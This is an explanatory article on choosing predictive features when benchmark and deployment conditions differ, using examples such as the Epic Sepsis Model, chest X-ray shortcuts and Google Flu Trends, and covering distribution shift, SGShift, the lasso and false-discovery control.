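# Selecting relevant signals from noisy, high-dimensional data when benchmark and deployment conditions differ

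## Why benchmark success can pick the wrong features

In statistics and machine learning, feature selection means choosing which measurements a predictor should use. A hospital may hold hundreds of measurements on each patient, and a forecaster of elections or wars has more news than anyone could read. Much of this material does not help with prediction. The usual method is to test each measurement on past cases with known results and keep the ones that predict well. This works if the past cases resemble the cases where the predictor will be used. Often they do not, and then a measurement that predicts very well on the old cases can make predictions worse on the new ones.

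### The basic terms, on a hospital ward

Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how this happens. The medical-records software company Epic Systems built the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

A *feature* is one measured input that a predictor may use, such as a temperature, a laboratory result or an order for antibiotics. The *outcome* is what it tries to predict, here whether the patient develops sepsis. A case with a known outcome is *labelled*. The *benchmark* is the data and scoring rule used to develop and test a predictor. The data here are records of past hospital stays. *Deployment* means the conditions of use, here a ward and a doctor who has not yet worked out what is wrong. *Feedback* is information about whether a prediction was right. It is patchy on a ward because a doctor who acts on an alert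 may prevent the sepsis it predicted. *Noise* is random variation, as when two patients with identical readings fare differently. A *setting* is one source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital or one year.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before any sign that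 clinicians had started to act (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order enters the record and the score rises. Such orders are very good predictors in past records, where they came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis. But an alert that relies on them reaches a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

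Any predictor might do badly early in a stay because the record is thin, but later results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. At Michigan, the drop was from 0.82 to 0.80. So early records do hold usable information, although the comparison with the older figures is rough because this study defined sepsis differently and covered later patients. Wong and colleagues say that using antibiotics as a feature was probably one of the first version's faults. The second version may still depend partly on clinicians'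 actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it in another hospital group. Under the sepsis definition on which the group had trained the model, the score did not drop when measured before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when measured before the first lactate order.

### Noise, too many candidates, and a systematic difference

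A feature that does well on the benchmark can do worse than expected in deployment for several reasons, which people often confuse because they produce the same symptom.

One reason is that noise can make a worthless feature look predictive. If a feature matches a two-way outcome half the time by chance, its measured match rate will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points in 100 cases and by about half a point in 10,000. More data therefore reduces the role of luck in choosing features, even though each single case stays as noisy as before.

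Another reason is having too many candidate features for the amount of data. With 1,000 worthless features and 100 cases, the best of them will match the outcome about 66% of the time by chance, which looks like a real signal (statisticians call this a false discovery). With 10,000 cases, the figure drops to about 52%, so more data helps here too.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem when benchmark and deployment differ systematically. A million more records of finished hospital stays would only confirm that blood-culture orders are associated with sepsis. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the same point about human judgement, that larger samples may not help when the mismatch between where people learn and where they apply what they learned is partly systematic.

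Adding training data from more places can even make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first on one hospital's images and then on those plus a second hospital's. They tested both versions on images from the two hospitals, divided the patients into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. The extra data lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations, even though it came from one of the hospitals in the test. Their explanation is that a disease is more common at one hospital than at the other, and that X-ray images carry traces of the hospital where they were taken. Those traces predict the disease in the pooled images but not within either hospital. In 37 of the 47 combinations, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based only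 on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as one would expect if the networks used this shortcut.

A model can fail both because some of its features fitted by chance and because conditions changed. Google Flu Trends estimated the share of American doctor visits due to flu from what people typed into the search engine. Its builders picked 45 variables out of 50 million search queries, and in their test the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that repeats the latest official figure, usually a week old. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. With 50 million candidates and a few years of weekly data, some of the chosen queries probably fitted by chance. But the flu also changed.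 There was an outbreak in the summer of 2009, and the training data, mostly about winter flu, had not prepared the model for it. People also searched because of news reports as well as symptoms. Google responded to the 2009 failure by raising the number of variables to about 160. The average error from then on was still 0.38 percentage points, as one would expect if changed conditions caused much of the error.

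### Two features, worked through

A small example isolates the systematic difference between benchmark and deployment. It has only two features, and its benchmark is so large that sampling error in its percentages is negligible.

Two outcomes are equally likely. Feature A agrees with the outcome 75% of the time everywhere. Feature B agrees 90% of the time in the benchmark and 40% in deployment. The two features' errors are independent given the outcome.

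When a feature agrees with the outcome with probability q, seeing it multiplies the odds of the outcome it points to by q/(1 − q), which is 3 for A and 9 for B. Because the errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule for the benchmark therefore gives A a weight of ln 3 = 1.10 and B a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and chooses the outcome with the larger total. Since B has the larger weight, the rule chooses B's answer when the features conflict as well as when they agree, so A never changes the result even though the rule gives it weight.

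| Case | Share in benchmark | Share in deployment | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B right | 67.5% | 30% | right |
| A wrong, B right | 22.5% | 10% | right |
| A right, B wrong | 7.5% | 45% | wrong |
| A wrong, B wrong | 2.5% | 15% | wrong |

The rule scores 90% on the benchmark and 40% in deployment, while feature A alone would have scored 75% in both. The rule is also overconfident in deployment. When the features agree, it assigns its prediction a 96% probability (odds of 27 to 1) but is right two times in three. When they conflict, it assigns 75% but is right 18% of the time.

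No use of B can raise deployment accuracy above 75%, even with full knowledge of the new conditions. B's correct weight in deployment is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which is a slight reason to predict the opposite of what B indicates, but too small ever to outweigh A.

Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to predict a binary label. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in all three data sets. The colour agreed 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given only greyscale images got 73.0% in the test.

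For squared error there is a general result. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) takes a predictor h and a feature that, in deployment, adds nothing about the outcome y once the valid features are in hand. Write h̄ for the same predictor averaged over that feature. Then, in deployment,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term measures how much the useless feature moves the predictions, and it can only add to the error. Suppose B's agreement in deployment fell to 50%, which is chance. The benchmark rule's probabilities would then have a mean squared error of 0.335, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. The last term accounts for 0.128 of that 0.335. The proof requires the feature to be completely uninformative, but the paper notes that real features that lose part of their link usually keep some of it. The result then applies only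 to the part that is lost.

### When B is the better bet

None of this makes B a bad choice in general. If its link to the outcome holds, B is right 90% of the time and A is a waste of 15 points. Let p be the chance that the link holds in deployment, and suppose that otherwise B drops to 40%. Following B has the higher expected accuracy only if

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.75,

which gives 0.5p > 0.35, or p > 0.70.

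The threshold for p rises as B's worst case gets worse. It is 0.625 if the worst case is 50% agreement, and about 0.81 if it is 10%, as with the coloured digits. The calculation also weights every percentage point equally, so someone for whom 40% accuracy would be a disaster should require p to be higher than 0.70.

The benchmark can't be used to estimate p, because every case in it comes from conditions in which B agrees 90% of the time. A larger benchmark would only measure that 90% more precisely. Evidence about p has to come from other hospitals, other years, an experiment, or knowledge of why B goes with the outcome. In the sepsis case, that knowledge was available to anyone who asked when a blood-culture order enters the record. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on a skin-cancer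 network for which such knowledge was also available. The network relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous.

In these cases the benchmark favours the wrong feature outright. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with ties. If B agreed 75% of the time in the benchmark, a rule that follows A and a rule that follows B would score the same, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. They found this in working systems for images, language and medical records. Networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training had equal benchmark scores but performed differently on tests under changed conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on benchmark-like data is not a reliable way to choose a model for other conditions.

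### Which part of the distribution changes

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) describes which cases occur, and P(Y|X) describes what the outcome tends to be for a case with given features. *Distribution shift* is any difference in P(X, Y) between benchmark and deployment. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the hospital starts to admit older patients, but a patient with given readings has the same risk as before. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same readings now go with a different risk. Some papers, including *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), use the term only when P(X) stays fixed, but it seldom does in practice. A feature is *stable* if it has the same relationship to the outcome in benchmark and deployment,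 and *unstable* otherwise.

In the worked example, A is stable and B is unstable. B alone points each way half the time in both the benchmark and deployment, so checking B's frequencies would not reveal a problem. But A and B conflict in 30% of benchmark cases and 55% of deployment cases, so strictly speaking both factors change.

The distinction matters because the benchmark is a much better guide under covariate shift than under concept shift. More benchmark data still helps under covariate shift if the benchmark includes enough of the kinds of cases that become common in use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared thousands of models on census and traffic tables. When they created a pure covariate shift by changing the mix of ages, benchmark accuracy accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. It accounted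 for only 4% when models predicted traffic accidents in California and then in Oregon, where most of the loss came from concept shift. Concept shift was also more common, causing most of the loss in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The researchers suspect the cause is missing features, such as local economic conditions that no column records. They expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains nearly everything that determines the label.

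Sometimes a change in P(Y|X) is undefined. If a benchmark contains only adults and deployment includes children, the benchmark has no P(Y|X) for children to compare with the one in deployment. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measures of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. Their own measure is well defined because it pairs each benchmark case mainly with similar deployment cases and compares the outcomes within pairs. Estimating it still requires labelled cases from both the benchmark and deployment.

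A procedure for choosing features therefore has to answer several questions. The order matters, since a poor answer to an early one spoils the rest:

1. How will deployment differ from the benchmark, and which features could that difference affect?
2. Which candidates predict the outcome better than luck would explain?
3. How many of them should the predictor use: a few strong ones or many weak ones?
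4. Does each feature's link to the outcome hold in settings other than the one that suggested it? An agent that can act may be able to find out by experiment, while a forecaster of one-off events has to argue from similar cases.
5. What test, run before deployment, would predict performance in use?
6. Once the predictor is in use, how can anyone tell whether it works if outcomes arrive late, in part or never?

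## Finding out how deployment will differ

The first step, which needs no statistics, is to list the conditions in which the predictor is trained beside those in which people will use it, and look for differences. The useful entries are concrete: which cases turn up, who records each feature and when, how common the outcome is, and what people do with the prediction.

How deployment will differ depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 data sets, describes two people with the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds that deserve an investigation, so the cases she must judge come from the same pool as her labelled ones. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he has to consider how next month's transactions will differ from last year's. If he relied on a benchmark suited to Alice's task,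 he would overestimate how well his model will catch new frauds.

### Six ways in which two settings can match or differ

Hogarth and colleagues offer a checklist for this comparison. They distinguish the learning setting, where a person gathers experience, from the target setting, where the person applies it. In their example, a personnel manager tests job applicants and hires only those who score above 10.

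| Case | How the settings compare | In the job example | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | None |
| B | They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Chance |
| C | The learning setting lacks some target cases | Nobody knows how low scorers would have performed | The manager's own hiring rule |
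| D | The learning setting includes cases that no longer occur | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it | A change in the applicant pool |
| E | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people hired get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance | The treatment of those selected |
| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | The choice of an irrelevant feature |

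Hogarth and colleagues call cases A and B kind learning environments and the other four wicked. With enough noise, predictions can still be worse in the kind case B than in the wicked case C. An environment that changes can also be kind if the cycle of change is visible in past data. Someone who has lived through several winters, for example, can predict the next one.

The decision maker's own actions produce some of these mismatches. The manager has no data on low scorers because the manager turned them away. In case E the test gets credit for what the mentors did. An extreme version is the New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid and was always right, because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Another version is the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process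 after a bad start and so never finds out whether the start was bad luck. In case D the cause is external, such as a local university lowering its admission standards. Case C can also have an external cause, as when someone has to predict beyond the range of past observations.

The type of mismatch is worth recording because the remedies differ. The manager could fill the gap in case C by hiring a few low scorers, but can't bring back the applicants who have gone in case D. Mismatches caused by the decision maker's actions are also easy to overlook, because some begin only with deployment. For example, records from before a hospital introduced a sepsis alert contain no patients whom doctors treated early because of the alert.

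The cases also differ in what happens to P(Y|X). If a given score still means the same thing, case D is a covariate shift and the old data still cover the people who apply. In case C, P(Y|X) is unknown for low scores. In case E, the recorded P(Y|X) is wrong for anyone who would not get the mentoring.

### What unlabelled deployment data can reveal

Features are usually available well before outcomes, so one way to check the written comparison is to see whether the features look different in deployment. In the two-feature example, A and B agree on 70% of benchmark cases and 45% of deployment cases, a difference large enough to notice with a hundred unlabelled cases. Those cases would also show that at least one of the features has become less accurate. If A were still right on 75% of cases and B on 90%, they would both be right on at least 65%, so they would agree at least that often.

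What they can't show is which feature changed. Suppose, as before, that the two features' errors are independent given the outcome. Let a and b be the shares of cases in which A and B are right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.45, which simplifies to (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = −0.1.

That is one equation with two unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. Here are three of them:

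| What happened | A right | B right | A and B agree | Benchmark rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B changed | 75% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Only A changed | 43.75% | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Both changed | 60% | 25% | 45% | 25% |

In each row, A and B also point each way half the time, so each of the four combinations of their values is equally frequent in all three rows. Even a million unlabelled cases would therefore look the same in every row. But the benchmark rule, which always follows B, is less accurate than chance in two of the rows and as accurate as it was on the benchmark in the other. Someone who saw the agreement rate fall and dropped B as a precaution would gain 35 percentage points of accuracy in the first row and lose 46 in the second.

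*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains that, in general, infinitely many changes could have produced the same deployment data without assumptions about what stayed the same or knowledge of the causal structure. A common solution is to assume that a unique smallest set of features generated the shift. That may be reasonable with hundreds of features, but it doesn't help here because "only A changed" and "only B changed" are equally small explanations.

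When a feature's distribution changes, knowing how the feature is recorded can help identify the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a step that joins two tables may have failed and filled in zeros for active listeners, who are no more likely to leave than before. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number from 0 to 1. They used a standard method that needs no outcomes and assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when listening had really fallen and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming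 that nothing had happened gave a smaller error, 0.09. An engineer who logs whether each join succeeded can tell the two cases apart without knowing who left.

A big change in the features may also be harmless. In the fraud data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), between 54% and 70% of the 376 features shifted significantly in each of four later periods, but a model trained on the first period showed no statistically significant loss of performance in any of them. An alarm triggered by any shift in a feature's distribution would have gone off in all four periods.

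There is some evidence that unlabelled data can give a rough idea of how large a concept shift is. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites had repeated the same social-science experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and similar features did not account for the differences between sites. But on a standardised scale, the shift in outcomes given those features was often smaller than the shift in the features themselves, so the shift in features could serve as a rough upper limit on the concept shift. The researchers expect this only where sites differ in many small, accidental ways, as when laboratories all try to follow one protocol. They say it may fail if recruitment changes from students to middle-aged people. Deployment often resembles that change in recruitment more closely.

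### Which shifts occur in practice

Much of the research on shifts starts from examples where accuracy fell, so it can't show how often a careful user should expect trouble. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) considered 242 diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. For each year from 2015 to 2020, they tested whether a model trained on that year's records beat one trained on the previous year's. Across the whole patient population, the newer model did better in 9.7% of 1,010 prediction tasks. In 93.0% of the tasks, however, they found some group of patients for whom the older model was clearly worse. This suggests that a stable average is weak evidence that nothing has changed, although the 93.0% figure is a poor guide to the typical patient because an algorithm searched for those groups.

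*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is the standard source for the size of the losses. It covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and politics. For each task, Gardner and colleagues trained models on some groups, then tested them on new cases from those groups and on a group they had held back, such as another region or type of insurance. The difference between the two accuracies is the *shift gap*. For boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones), the gap ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.49, for predicting whether a pupil at an unfamiliar school would get the next question right. The benchmark includes only tasks that had a gap.

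In a comparison of 19 methods, many of them designed to withstand shifts, none consistently beat boosted trees. The robust methods that narrowed the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and on the held-back group tended to do so by being less accurate on the benchmark. Across tasks and methods, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.81.

The gap correlated most strongly with how much the outcome's frequency had changed (0.71). Together with benchmark accuracy, this change accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on the held-back groups. That is a good reason to include the expected frequency in the written comparison. A hospital may know roughly how common a disease is at another site long before it has outcomes for individual patients there.

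Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and concept shift, and suggested tentatively that covariate shift drives much of the remaining gap. This is in tension with WhyShift, a benchmark covering five tables, 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations, in which Liu and colleagues traced most large losses to concept shift. To divide a loss between the two kinds of shift, Liu and colleagues reweight the cases from both places to a common mix of features that gives most weight to cases frequent in both. Any difference in accuracy on this common mix must come from concept shift, and the rest of the loss comes from the change in the mix.

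In the two-feature example, A and B agree in 58.5% of the cases in the common mix and conflict in the other 41.5%. On that mix, the benchmark rule is right 87.5% of the time under benchmark conditions and 46.6% under deployment conditions. So concept shift accounts for 41 of the 50 points lost, and the larger share of conflicts accounts for the other 9.

The two benchmarks contradict each other less than they seem to. A change in how often the outcome occurs can follow from a change in P(X), in P(Y|X) or in both, so TableShift's main correlation doesn't favour either explanation. WhyShift's count covers only pairs of places or periods with large losses. WhyShift splits each loss directly, so it gives better evidence about causes, but only for census and traffic tables.

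Later work has mostly confirmed the older findings. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), the team's enlarged version of WhyShift, covered 8 data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. Choices such as the type of model mattered more than the details of the robust method.

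Newer models have not removed the problem. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a very large number of tables that can make predictions in a new table from labelled examples, without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks and reported gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 in AUROC. Models trained on real tables scored higher than those trained on synthetic ones, but their gaps were no smaller. In *Beyond IID*, tabular foundation models led on small data sets with randomly chosen test cases, but older methods led when the test cases came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. *TabReD* (2024) tested models on industrial data in which the test cases come later than the training cases. Boosted trees and simple networks did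 best, and the gains of more complicated networks on earlier benchmarks did not carry over.

### When features go missing

Sometimes a feature is missing in deployment because a sensor has failed or a clinic doesn't run the test. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *TabFSBench* with 12 data sets and 24 models. They trained each model on complete data, then deleted features from the test cases and filled the blanks with the training average, or with the most common value for categories. On yes-or-no tasks, the boosted-tree program XGBoost lost 7.6% of its original accuracy when a fifth of the features were missing, 21.8% at two fifths and 32.8% at four fifths. CatBoost, a similar program, lost 3.5%, 10.5% and 23.8%.

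Some models' performance barely fell when features were missing, but these models had often performed worse to begin with. A network called NODE lost only 0.9% when a fifth of the features were missing, but it had ranked 22nd of the 24 models with all of them present. The loss grew with the missing features' combined correlation with the outcome (the two had a correlation of 0.74). So performance falls most when the features that look best on the benchmark are missing, and the written comparison should record whether each of them will always be available in deployment.

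Still, a missing feature can do less damage than a misleading one. When the values of A and B are coded as +1 and −1, each feature has an average of 0. If B is missing and its average is used instead, the benchmark rule relies on A alone and is right 75% of the time, compared with 40% when B is present but misleading. Replacing a doubtful feature with its average is therefore an easy emergency measure when the remaining features are decent predictors.

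### Finding the changed features with a few labelled cases

Labelling a few deployment cases can show which feature changed, even when a million unlabelled cases could not. When A and B conflict in deployment, A is right in 82% of cases if only B changed, and B is right in 92% if only A changed. If we label nine such cases and conclude that the feature that was right less often is the one that changed, we will be wrong at most 1.3% of the time. We would need many more labels if we used cases where A and B agree.

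When data has many features, it is important to find out which examples would be informative to label. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 and applied it in Puerto Rico, where accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower. They fitted one model to each place, then used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models disagreed most. These were largely college graduates in fields such as business and education. Adding 250 labelled people from that group to the training data helped more than adding 250 Puerto Ricans chosen at random.

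The description also led the researchers to consider language, since many of these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added a feature for English proficiency from the census survey, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference when they applied the Californian model in South Dakota.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also begins with groups. A domain expert sets the minimum group size and the minimum performance loss that matter. The method then tests whether any group exceeds both before looking for the variables responsible.

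SGShift goes directly to the features. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, built it for situations with plenty of labelled benchmark cases and few labelled deployment cases. It works as follows:

1. Train a predictor on the benchmark and freeze it. For a yes-or-no outcome, let h(x) be the log-odds that it assigns to a case with features x.
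2. On the labelled deployment cases, fit a correction, so that the new log-odds are h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ, with one coefficient δ for each of the p features.
3. Choose the coefficients that minimise the average prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₚ|). The penalty keeps a coefficient at exactly zero unless it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.
4. Read off the features with non-zero coefficients. These are the suspects, and the sign shows whether the feature now points more or less strongly towards the outcome.

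In the two-feature example, the benchmark predictor's log-odds are 1.10A + 2.20B. If only B changed, the correct log-odds in deployment are 1.10A − 0.41B, so the correction is −2.60 for B and 0 for A. If only A changed, the correction is −1.35 for A and 0 for B. With real data, the penalty would shrink these values somewhat towards zero.

SGShift has to learn only what changed between the benchmark and deployment. The alternative is to train a separate model on the deployment cases and subtract the benchmark model from it. With few deployment cases, that separate model would be noisy, and its noise would appear as small differences across many features.

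Two additions to SGShift guard against wrongly flagging features as changed. The frozen predictor may have been wrong about a feature all along, which would look like a change. One version therefore fits an extra correction that applies to both benchmark and deployment, with a lighter penalty so that it absorbs the old errors first. Another version adds a "knockoff" of every feature, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no information of its own about the outcome. This version flags a feature only if its coefficient is clearly larger than its copy's.

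Lyu and colleagues tested the method on data in which they knew which features had changed. They took three sets of medical records with 30 to 64 features, replaced the outcomes with simulated ones, and changed how randomly chosen features were linked to the outcome. They then measured each method's AUROC for telling changed features from unchanged ones. When few features had changed, the knockoff version scored between 0.86 and 0.99, and three methods that compare separately trained models scored between 0.64 and 0.83. When more than 60% had changed, the knockoff version still scored between 0.82 and 0.95. On one data set, it found over half of the changed features with 100 labelled deployment cases and over 85% with 500, while wrongly flagging 5% of the unchanged ones.

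A procedure that strictly limits false alarms can miss many of the features that changed. When few features had changed, one that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged features kept that share to at most 5% on average, but it found between 21% and 92% of the changed features, depending on the data set. So even if such a procedure flags nothing, some features may still have changed.

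The evidence from real data is less direct, because nobody knows the right answer. Lyu and colleagues looked at 87 cases in which an income model from one American state did worse in another. In every case, a correction that used fewer than half of the features made up for the loss, and in many cases fewer than 5% were enough. They also compared COVID-19 patients from before 2022 with patients from January 2022, when the Omicron variant was dominant. The feature most strongly implicated was respiratory failure, which had become a weaker sign that a patient would be admitted to hospital. This fits laboratory evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less easily.

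A short correction that restores accuracy does not prove that only a few links changed. SGShift can identify only features that are in the table, so for the Californian model in Puerto Rico, it could have identified education or occupation but not English, which someone still had to think of.

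## Screening many candidate features against chance

Once the differences between benchmark and deployment are written down, the remaining candidate features still have to predict the outcome better than chance. The methods for checking this use only benchmark data, so a blood-culture order would pass all of them.

### Filters, wrappers and the lasso

A *filter* scores features without training the predictor, for instance by each one's correlation with the outcome, and keeps the best. A *wrapper* trains the predictor on many different sets of features and keeps the set that performs best. An *embedded* method, as *LLM4FS* (2025) classifies it, selects features as part of training.

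Filters that score one feature at a time are fast, but they miss features that matter only in combination. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two coin flips and an outcome that occurs when exactly one coin lands heads. Neither flip alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it. A wrapper could find the pair, but 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs, and each extra set the wrapper tries is another opportunity for a good fit by chance.

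The best-known embedded method is the *lasso*, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for linear predictors. In its usual form it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where i runs over the labelled cases and j over the features, all on the same scale. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty of λ for each unit of coefficient, and a larger λ leaves fewer features in the predictor.

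To see why some coefficients end up at exactly zero, suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that each one's squared values add up to 1. Let bⱼ be the coefficient that feature j would get without the penalty. Each coefficient βⱼ can then be found separately by minimising (bⱼ − βⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|. Moving βⱼ from zero towards bⱼ by a tiny ε reduces the error by about 2|bⱼ|ε and adds λε to the penalty. If |bⱼ| is at most λ/2, the move doesn't reduce the total, so the coefficient stays at zero. Otherwise the coefficient stops λ/2 short of bⱼ. With λ = 0.4, for example, coefficients of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, −0.1 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, shrinks them but seldom makes any of them exactly zero.

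Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of a blood marker from eight measurements of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept three of the measurements: the cancer's volume, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. It also shrank the coefficient for volume from 0.69 to 0.56.

### What chance alone produces

If 1,000 features are pure noise and there are 200 labelled cases, a test at the 5% level will pass about 50 of the features, because it passes any whose correlation with the outcome is beyond about ±0.14. The best of the 1,000 will typically have a correlation near 0.24. Its *p-value*, the probability that a worthless feature would do at least this well by luck, is about 0.0007, which would be convincing if it were the only feature tested.

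Combining the features makes the chance correlation even stronger. If someone takes the 50 that passed, flips the sign of those with negative correlations and adds them up, the total will have a correlation of about 0.76 with the outcome in those 200 cases, but none in new cases.

The lasso does not prevent this by itself, because someone has to choose λ. The usual method is *cross-validation*, which divides the cases into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, measures the error on the tenth, repeats this with each part in turn, and picks the λ with the lowest average error. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, tested this on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They left six promising genes alone and turned the other 4,082 into noise by shuffling their values across samples. The lasso with the cross-validated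 λ included 14 of the shuffled genes. Cross-validation picks λ for prediction accuracy, and a λ large enough to keep out all the noise would also shrink the useful coefficients too far to predict well.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%. But with 1,000 features and 200 cases, a feature would need a correlation of about 0.28 to pass, so many useful but weaker features would fail.

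Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting something else, the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m features and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a tolerable share q, such as 5%, and give the p-value at rank i a limit of i × q/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Keep that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

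Their own example comes from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, which compared patients on 15 measures. The same arithmetic applies to 15 features. These are the six smallest p-values, with q = 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within it? | Within the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | yes | yes |
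| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | no | no |

The other nine p-values also exceed their limits, so the procedure keeps four results. Bonferroni keeps three, and an uncorrected 5% test would keep nine. The fourth result is the difference in deaths, the one most people would care about.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the expected share of false discoveries is at most q if the tests are independent. With the 1,000 noise features, the procedure would therefore select nothing 95% of the time. Later work extended the proof to some kinds of dependence, but hundreds of features from the same patients are usually correlated in more complicated ways. According to Candès and colleagues, the average share normally stays below q even then, but the share can vary widely between data sets. The procedure may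 select nothing in most of them, and the share may far exceed q when it does select something.

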